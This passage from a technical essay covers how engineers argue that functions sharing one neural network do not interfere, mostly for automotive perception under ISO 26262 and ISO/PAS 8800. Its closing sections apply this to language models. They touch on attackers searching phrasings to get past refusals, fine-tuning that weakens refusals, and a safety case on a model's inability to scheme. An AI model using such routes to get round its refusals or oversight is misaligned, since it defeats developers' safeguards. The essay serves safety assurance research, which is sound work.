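They draw the system as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread from the first to the second. A function counts as independent of the learned obstacle detector if no chain of arrows connects the two in either direction. Their theorem concerns a safety layer that uses the output of such a function, in this case lane detection. If the lane output is correct and the obstacle detector is wrong, the probability of an unsafe result remains zero, as it was before the layer used lane detection.

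Under a companion theorem, the safety layer must not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because one fault in a shared upstream function can make both fail. The backbone is upstream of every head, so this result also rules out using an activation monitor as the safety layer.

Under this definition, however, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent if no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. Two heads on one backbone meet that condition, since each has an arrow from the backbone but neither has an arrow to the other. Yet a backbone failure can make both wrong at once. In ISO 26262 terms, the definition rules out cascading failures between the two functions but not common-cause failures.

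The theorem remains true because it covers only cases where the lane output is correct. It does not cover how often the lane output is correct when the obstacle detector has failed, which a shared backbone affects. If each output is wrong once in 1,000 scenes, both are wrong once in a million scenes when their failures are fully independent, and about once in 10,000 when a tenth of the failures share a cause. The theorem holds in both cases, but the car is left unprotected about a hundred times as often in the second.

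Bansal and colleagues analyse what happens outside the guarantee. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe driving, *f*₂ the probability that an undetected obstacle does so, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both outputs are wrong, the risk is *f*₁ with the original safety layer, *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the layer that uses lanes, and *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the risks are 50, 62.5 and 75 per cent, so using lanes halves the safety layer's reduction in risk. Bansal and colleagues defend this by comparing lane detection to the brakes, since a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. But a lane error that might only have let the car drift can now also make the safety layer ignore an obstacle ahead.

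Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer by pairing it with TransFuser++, a network that drives a simulated car using camera and lidar data. They made the network behave as if the road were empty by replaying its actions from a run without obstacles. They repeated each test ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
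| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the original safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that uses lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The original layer was safe but stopped for obstacles it could have passed, and adding lane information prevented most of those stops. The tests assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they did not cover a failure inside TransFuser++ that corrupts its lane and obstacle outputs together.

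Sending information the other way, from the safety layer to the network, is less risky because the verified layer still makes the final decision and relies on no information from the network. When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it can send the learned driver the obstacle's location and request a new plan, which it also checks. If no acceptable plan arrives, the layer brakes. TransFuser++ cannot take such instructions, so the researchers tested this with a different planner, which completed 29 of 39 routes.

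### What a simple checker cannot see

The lidar layer can replace the network only for detecting whether a large enough object is in the way. It cannot recognise a red light, interpret a police officer's gesture or predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Its guarantee assumes static obstacles, so it doesn't cover a crossing pedestrian. Developers use neural networks for perception because nobody knows how to write simple rules for these tasks.

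Fenn and colleagues cite a related objection, that the primary system will almost certainly have better perception than its monitors. Making the monitors more capable also makes them harder to verify. Many monitors that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, which brings back the problem of correlated errors seen in the previous experiments.

Stopping is not always safe either. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 contains an unstated assumption that a vehicle is safe once it has switched off a faulty function, but an automated car in fast traffic has to keep driving. Its fallback must at least be able to steer the car to a safe place, which requires locating the lane.

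The problem is worse for refusal in a language model. A filter for a fixed list of words is simple enough to verify completely, but anyone can describe a weapon without using those words, and a chemistry student may use them innocently. A checker that judges what a request means must understand language about as well as the model it checks. At present that requires another language model, which can't realistically be expected to be perfect and would probably make many of the same mistakes. A simple checker works better when the danger is a specific action. For example, if a model controls laboratory equipment, a short program can refuse every order for a listed substance, whatever reason the model gives.

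## What would a credible non-interference argument have to show?

A carmaker that wants to keep its parking feature at QM has to persuade an assessor that the feature cannot make the car fail to detect a pedestrian. Developers in many safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The car industry's guidance on AI calls it an assurance argument. In addition to showing that the system passed its tests, the developer must explain why those tests would have revealed the danger.

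### What the official documents ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to learned components. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how developers build an assurance argument for a particular project. It covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the result. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) places the argument at the start of the process, before data management and model development.

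*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the guidance to a camera that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many images show each sign and the car's stopping distance. The network must detect a sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Every test needs a pass or fail criterion, and people outside the development team create the final test images.

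That network recognises only traffic signs, so the example involves no unrelated function in the same model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a simulated pedestrian emergency brake, also uses a standalone network and leaves coexistence with other driver-assistance functions to future work.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as the requirements. They cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that keep AI systems safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. In May 2024, the Serbian standards institute still listed the project as a single working draft. It now has several parts. The institute's page for Part 3, which covers examples of application, shows that comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

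### A chain of claims

An argument that two functions in one network do not interfere can combine these requirements with the older theory of partitioning. Claims marked "synthesis" in the table adapt an established idea to neural networks, and none of the standards discussed here requires them in this form.

| Subject | What the developer has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protected function | Its outputs, their required quality and how much other functions may change them | Outputs and quality established; limit on change is synthesis |
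| Reference system | What the outputs would be without the other function | Established for partitioned computers; synthesis for networks |
| Routes | Every route of interference is blocked, bounded or tested | Established for multicore chips; synthesis for networks |
| Size of the effect | A worst-case bound, or a statistical one with reasons for trusting it | Established |
| Common causes | Which failures the functions share, and what protects against them | Established |
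| Trusted part | A small mechanism, developed to the highest grade involved, enforces the boundary | Established for kernels; synthesis for networks |
| Updates | Which evidence each change invalidates | Re-evaluation established; the detailed rules are synthesis |

The claims depend on one another. A bound on the parking signal proves little if parking can also affect the detector through an unlisted route, and a complete list of routes does not help if the next update can add one.

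### Stating what must not change

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that engineers can specify pedestrian detection precisely. Its requirements apply when radar detects an object the car would reach in less than four seconds. The network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Five images take half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres.

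A non-interference claim also needs a limit on how much the parking feature may change these results. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians by itself and 7 per cent with the parking feature added. It still meets the requirement, but it misses 40 per cent more pedestrians. An unchanged overall rate can also hide losses in some cases if there are gains in others, as average accuracy did in the tests of forgetting.

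The developer should compare results sequence by sequence. In the camera network, a sequence is "disturbed" if the detector meets its limits without the parking function but violates them with it. The developer might claim that parking disturbs fewer than one sequence in a million. The limits must cover false alarms too, because a driver has almost no chance to counteract sudden braking for a pedestrian who is not there.

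A single combined score would be a poor measure of non-interference, because an update could reduce false alarms and increase missed pedestrians without changing the score. Hawkins uses a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and notes that developers must justify how its threshold satisfies each separate requirement.

### Choosing what to compare with

Rushby's standard suggests comparing the shared network with a separate pedestrian network, much as Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models. This can show whether training the shared network on parking as well made pedestrian detection worse on average, but it cannot reveal very rare effects. Suppose two pedestrian networks, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, give different results on one sequence in 1,000. If the shared network also differs from each of them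 on one sequence in 1,000, the comparison shows no sign of interference, but it would miss an effect that occurs in only one sequence in a million.

A second comparison uses the same pedestrian weights with parking's contribution set to zero. If the computation is deterministic, any difference between the two results for the same images must come from parking. This comparison cannot detect damage to the weights from training on parking, so the developer needs both comparisons unless parking had no part in training the detector.

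Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest a different comparison for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their example is the principle that a learned system should be at least as good overall as a human or a system without AI. This principle allows an improvement in one area to compensate for a loss in another, but under a non-interference claim, better parking cannot make up for worse pedestrian detection.

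### Corrupting, retraining and removing the parking module

Suppose the developer trains the backbone and pedestrian head without parking data, freezes them, including their normalisation constants, and then adds a parking module. This module reads the backbone's features and sends one number to the pedestrian head, because the locations of parked cars may help it detect someone stepping out between them. A limiter keeps this number between −0.5 and 0.5.

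This design blocks or limits the known routes of interference. Freezing blocks changes to the shared weights, and the limiter bounds the only activation that parking sends to the detector. The module does not write to the backbone, so it cannot affect normalisation or attention there. It has its own scale for storing numbers, and ordinary partitioning protects the detector's memory and processor time. The design has no router, so experts cannot fill up. An independent reviewer should still look for routes missing from this list, because the older argument for partitioned computers failed on multicore chips by omitting some.

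The developer can then interfere with the module on purpose.

| Test | What to measure on pedestrian detection | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the module | Misses, false alarms, position errors and response time under the most harmful signal | More disturbed sequences than allowed, a late answer, or a signal outside the limits |
| Retrain the module, including on wrong labels | Whether any protected weight changed, then the same outputs | Any change to a protected weight, or an effect larger than the corruption test allowed |
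| Remove the module | The same outputs with the signal at zero | Detection no longer meets its own requirements |

For corruption tests, the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests altering individual weights to imitate hardware faults, but random damage may be too mild to reveal interference. If the module sent 1,000 numbers instead of one, a random signal of length 10 would typically change a reading along any one direction by 10/√1,000, or about 0.3, while a signal of the same length aimed in that direction would change it by 10. The developer should therefore search for the most harmful signal, which is easy here because the module sends only one number, between −0.5 and 0.5.

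Suppose the network reports a pedestrian when the score is above 1.5, and the parking signal is added to that score. A nearby pedestrian with a score of 3 is still detected whatever the module does, but a distant one with a score of 1.8 can fall to 1.3 and go undetected. The limiter alone therefore does not establish non-interference, and the developer must find out how often pedestrians score this close to the threshold. Narrower limits would put fewer pedestrians at risk but would also make the parking information less useful.

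Retraining allows a more exact check, because a program can compare the protected weights before and after. The developer should retrain several times, with good data, very little data and deliberately wrong labels. If the protected weights stay the same and the limiter works, no retrained module can send a signal that the corruption test did not cover.

Removing the module shows whether pedestrian detection depends on it. Suppose the detector is allowed to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians, and it misses 5 per cent with the parking signal and 8 per cent without it. Losing the parking feature would then violate a safety requirement, so parking could not stay at QM. If detection improves after removal, the module was interfering, even if every requirement was met. As with GRAM, passing the removal test is little evidence about whether the module can corrupt detection while it is present.

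### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the true probability of a disturbed sequence is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a disturbance. A single disturbance raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a test planned to allow one disturbance would need about 4.7 million trials.

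Recording three million images at ten a second takes 83 hours, but yields far fewer than three million independent trials because neighbouring images are almost identical. If the car meets ten pedestrians an hour and each meeting counts as one trial, collecting three million trials takes 300,000 hours. The developer can replay the recordings after each update, but still has to collect them before the first test.

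Industry targets lead to similar numbers. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language news report, describes a new international standards project, led jointly by Chinese and American experts, to add measurable indicators to the general principles in existing standards. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers must then divide among the AI subsystems. Demonstrating that rate for the whole system takes about 30,000 hours without an incident. If interference from parking is allowed 1 per cent of that rate, its limit is one incident in a million hours. Testing this directly would take three million hours, or 125 days of continuous driving by 1,000 cars.

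Passing a test is weaker evidence if the developer tried many versions of an update before one passed. Suppose 20 versions each disturb one sequence in a million. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the three-million-trial test by luck. If the developer tests them on separate sets of scenes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The developer should report the failed versions too, and set a stricter threshold when there are many attempts.

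### Worst cases and averages

Dong and colleagues argue that checking for any possible failure is neither necessary nor realistic for learned components. A network is almost never correct under every possible change to every input, and people accept some risk in all practical applications. They prefer to estimate how often the network fails in use.

Statistical testing works for road scenes, which engineers can sample. It works less well for future faults in the parking module, because nobody knows how likely each fault is. Three million clean trials with one corrupted module provide little evidence about a different corruption.

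A developer can combine the two approaches by sampling scenes and checking, for each one, whether *any* permitted parking signal would disturb detection. A scene fails if even one signal would. Three million scenes without a failure would support the claim that fewer than one scene in a million is vulnerable to any parking fault within the limits. This claim is statistical across scenes but covers the worst case for the parking module. If each check takes a minute, 1,000 computers can finish in 50 hours. The formal bounds described earlier could make these checks rigorous, provided the verifier can handle the part of the network that receives the signal.

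### Why ordinary driving can miss the dangerous scenes

The overall rate of disturbance depends on what the car encounters:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of a type of scene) × (disturbance rate in that type).

Suppose parking disturbs detection whenever an unusual parking sign appears beside a pedestrian, and at no other time. If this combination occurs in one sequence in 10 million, a test of three million sequences has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. The developer will probably see no failure, and the claim that interference occurs in less than one sequence in a million will be correct. If a city then adopts the sign and the combination appears in one sequence in 10,000, the rate will be 100 times the claimed limit, although the network is unchanged.

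TR 5469 warns that a statistical bound holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data encountered in use. It suggests adding more examples of rare events with serious consequences, so that their frequency in the test reflects their risk. If 30,000 sequences with the unusual sign produce no disturbance, the upper bound for that type of scene is one in 10,000. If these scenes later make up one sequence in 1,000, they would add at most one disturbance in 10 million sequences.

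The developer has to think of a combination of conditions before testing it. Hawkins describes asking experts which conditions are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog combined with partly hidden signs in poor light. Images of those conditions test the detector well, but the parking function may interfere in different images. A more direct method would be to search for scenes in which changing the parking signal changes the pedestrian score most. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* relies on a systematic grid of simulated scenarios and recommends search methods as a supplement.

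No search covers everything a road may contain. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey of car computing, reports that safety cases for neural networks in conditions absent from their training data are an open research problem. A non-interference argument has the same problem wherever it relies on sampled scenes instead of a proof.

### Shared failures, enforcement and updates

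Comparing the network with and without the parking module does not reveal failures that affect both versions. If mud covers the camera, both miss the pedestrian and the test shows no difference. The developer must list such common causes and deal with them separately. They do not disprove freedom from interference, but they matter if the parking module is also a backup for detecting people.

The trusted part of this design is the limiter, the program that checks the protected weights, and the code that loads them. Each is ordinary software, so engineers can develop it to the same grade as the detector and put it in a partition. The training program needs scrutiny too, because an error in it could update weights that the developer believed were frozen. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools used to build AI models.

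ISO/PAS 8800 also covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New weights in the parking module | Check of the protected weights, limiter and response time |
| Wider limits on the parking signal | Bound on its effect and the tests of vulnerable scenes |
| A second signal from parking to the detector | List of routes and every claim that relies on it |
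| New backbone or pedestrian weights | All evidence about the detector and its isolation |
| A new country or camera | Statistics on scenes and the detector's own tests |

The first row makes isolation worth the effort. If the developer has to produce all the evidence again after every parking update, isolation gains them little over building the whole network to the highest grade.

### Arguments from inside the network

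Engineers would need fewer tests if they could divide a trained network into parts they understand. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, include this idea in a template for a safety case. They argue that images vary too much for testing and robustness checks to be enough, so the developer also needs evidence that the network uses sensible concepts and reasoning. For example, a pedestrian detector might need to recognise heads and feet and follow rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".

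They propose finding places inside the network where its intermediate results correspond to such concepts. The developer deletes weak connections, splits the network at those places, and evaluates and partly retrains the smaller networks. An assessor can then examine each one separately. This would address the difficulty Salay and colleagues identified, that one large network has no components to assess.

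Schwalbe and Schels tested only the first step, which is finding a concept. Their small classifier recognised 15 types of traffic sign with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then trained a simple detector on the activations of the classifier's third convolutional layer to find the digit 3 on speed-limit signs, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true locations, where 1 is perfect. The best training method averaged 0.47 over ten runs, but only 0.09 without a preliminary training step. They could set more than half of the detector's weights to zero without making it worse.

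The result suggests that the layer holds usable information about the digit, but it does not show that the network can be split there. When a detector finds "3" in the activations, the later layers still receive all the other information in them. A real boundary would pass on only the named concepts. With an overlap of 0.47, the digit's location passed to the later layers would also often be wrong.

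TR 5469 warns more generally that explaining the decision process in a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. In the camera network, an engineer could correctly identify the features for heads and feet in the middle of the backbone, but a later layer could still mix them with a parking signal. An explanation can help an engineer find routes of interference, but it cannot show that the engineer has found them all.

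*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes a transformer with separate encoders for different sensors, and compares their independence to ISO 26262's requirement that redundant subsystems have no common-cause failures. Separate encoders remove some shared weights, but they feed into a shared fusion stage, where one encoder's output can affect how the network uses another's. An engineer can use the structural similarity to decide where to look for independence, but still needs tests or proofs to show it.

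### What changes for a language model

Refusal in a general-purpose language model is hard even to specify as a protected function. It is harder to define than pedestrian detection, because whether an answer about chemistry helps someone build a weapon depends on the answer's details and on what the reader already knows. The input can also be any text, in any language, with a long conversation before it. A developer can write a policy and a set of test requests, but these cover only part of the function.

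People also choose the inputs deliberately, which undermines the 3/*n* rule. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the model's refusals. A road scene that rare would stay rare, but an attacker who tries a million random phrasings has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then use it repeatedly and publish it.

A narrower claim is more realistic, for instance that a customer's added module does not weaken an approved model's refusals. To test this, the developer can corrupt the module, retrain it on hostile data and remove it, as in the camera network. The tolerance should apply to the rate of harmful answers, because a small drop in refusals can mean a large rise in harmful answers. If refusals fall from 99.9 to 99 per cent, harmful answers become ten times as common. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the developer needs to try each request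 several times.

Published safety cases for language models mostly do not argue non-interference. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that scheming would require both great stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of these. An argument from inability does not rely on one function restraining another, so it does not require refusal to be isolated.

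The case still shows how hard it is to meet the other claims in the chain. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" included its memory, tools and guardrails, and nobody can list the routes of interference without knowing that. They wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid, since developers are trying to improve many of the abilities it assumes are missing.

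Isolation matters more when the model has a dangerous ability and safeguards restrain it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments based on controls on the system from arguments based on the model's own behaviour. Its example of a control argument includes the claims that nobody will modify the system to unlock the ability or steal the weights. These claims remove the need for isolation because they rule out the changes that would test it. An example of a behaviour argument relies on training that makes the model refuse "across tested scenarios". If customers can fine-tune the model, this argument also needs the claim that their changes cannot affect refusal.

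Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they did not crash in tests. They also note that the field lacks established standards from which to derive safety requirements, and doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose networks. Their criticism applies directly to isolation, which has to be created before and during training, when a developer decides which data may change which weights. Tests at release can still reveal that this separation failed.
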